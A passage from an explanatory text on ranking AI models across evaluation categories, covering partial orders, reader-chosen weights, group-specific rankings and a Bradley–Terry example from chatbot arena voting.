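An operator can also leave some pairs of models unranked, placing A above B only if A ranks at least as high in every category and higher in at least one. This order can't contradict a category ranking or contain a cycle. It is also monotone if the category rankings are, because a better result for A can't make A lose a lead in any category.

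The drawback is that most models may have no definite place. In the earlier example with leads instead of ties, A ranks above B and D, and C ranks above B, in both categories. The other three pairs stay unranked. Real score tables can leave a much larger share of pairs unranked. Among the five leading models on HELM Long Context, only one of the ten pairs has an agreed order, with GPT-4.1 above GPT-4.1 mini.

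Ignoring small deficits would let us rank more pairs, but the rankings may not be transitive. A could rank above B, and B above C, without A ranking above C, because two small deficits in writing can add up to one too large to ignore.

Readers can instead choose their own weights. Jung and colleagues built an interface in which people select the kinds of request that matter to them, weight them and watch the ranking change. They tried it with ten practitioners. If such a tool averages category ratings with the reader's weights, each personal ranking meets both demands. The site could also report the weight at which two models swap places. In the example where A leads by 30 points in coding and trails by 20 in writing, A is ahead whenever coding has more than 40% of the weight. With personal rankings, readers lose a common standard, and a developer can advertise whichever weights put its model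 first.

Moondra and colleagues propose publishing a few rankings for different groups instead of a single ranking for everybody. They also apply the idea to choosing models, and report that six models chosen this way covered twice as many votes as the top six in the overall ranking.

Haghtalab and colleagues, who keep a single list, give an example in which 60% of users rank six models from *a* to *f* and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. Bradley–Terry puts *a*, *b* and *c* on top, so a user in the minority who tries only the top three sees only their three least favourite models. In a second population, every pair of models gets the same result as in the first, but every user's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. The two populations can't be told apart from pooled votes, so the proposed method asks each user for several comparisons. To use it, Arena would have to collect more than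 one vote from each visitor.
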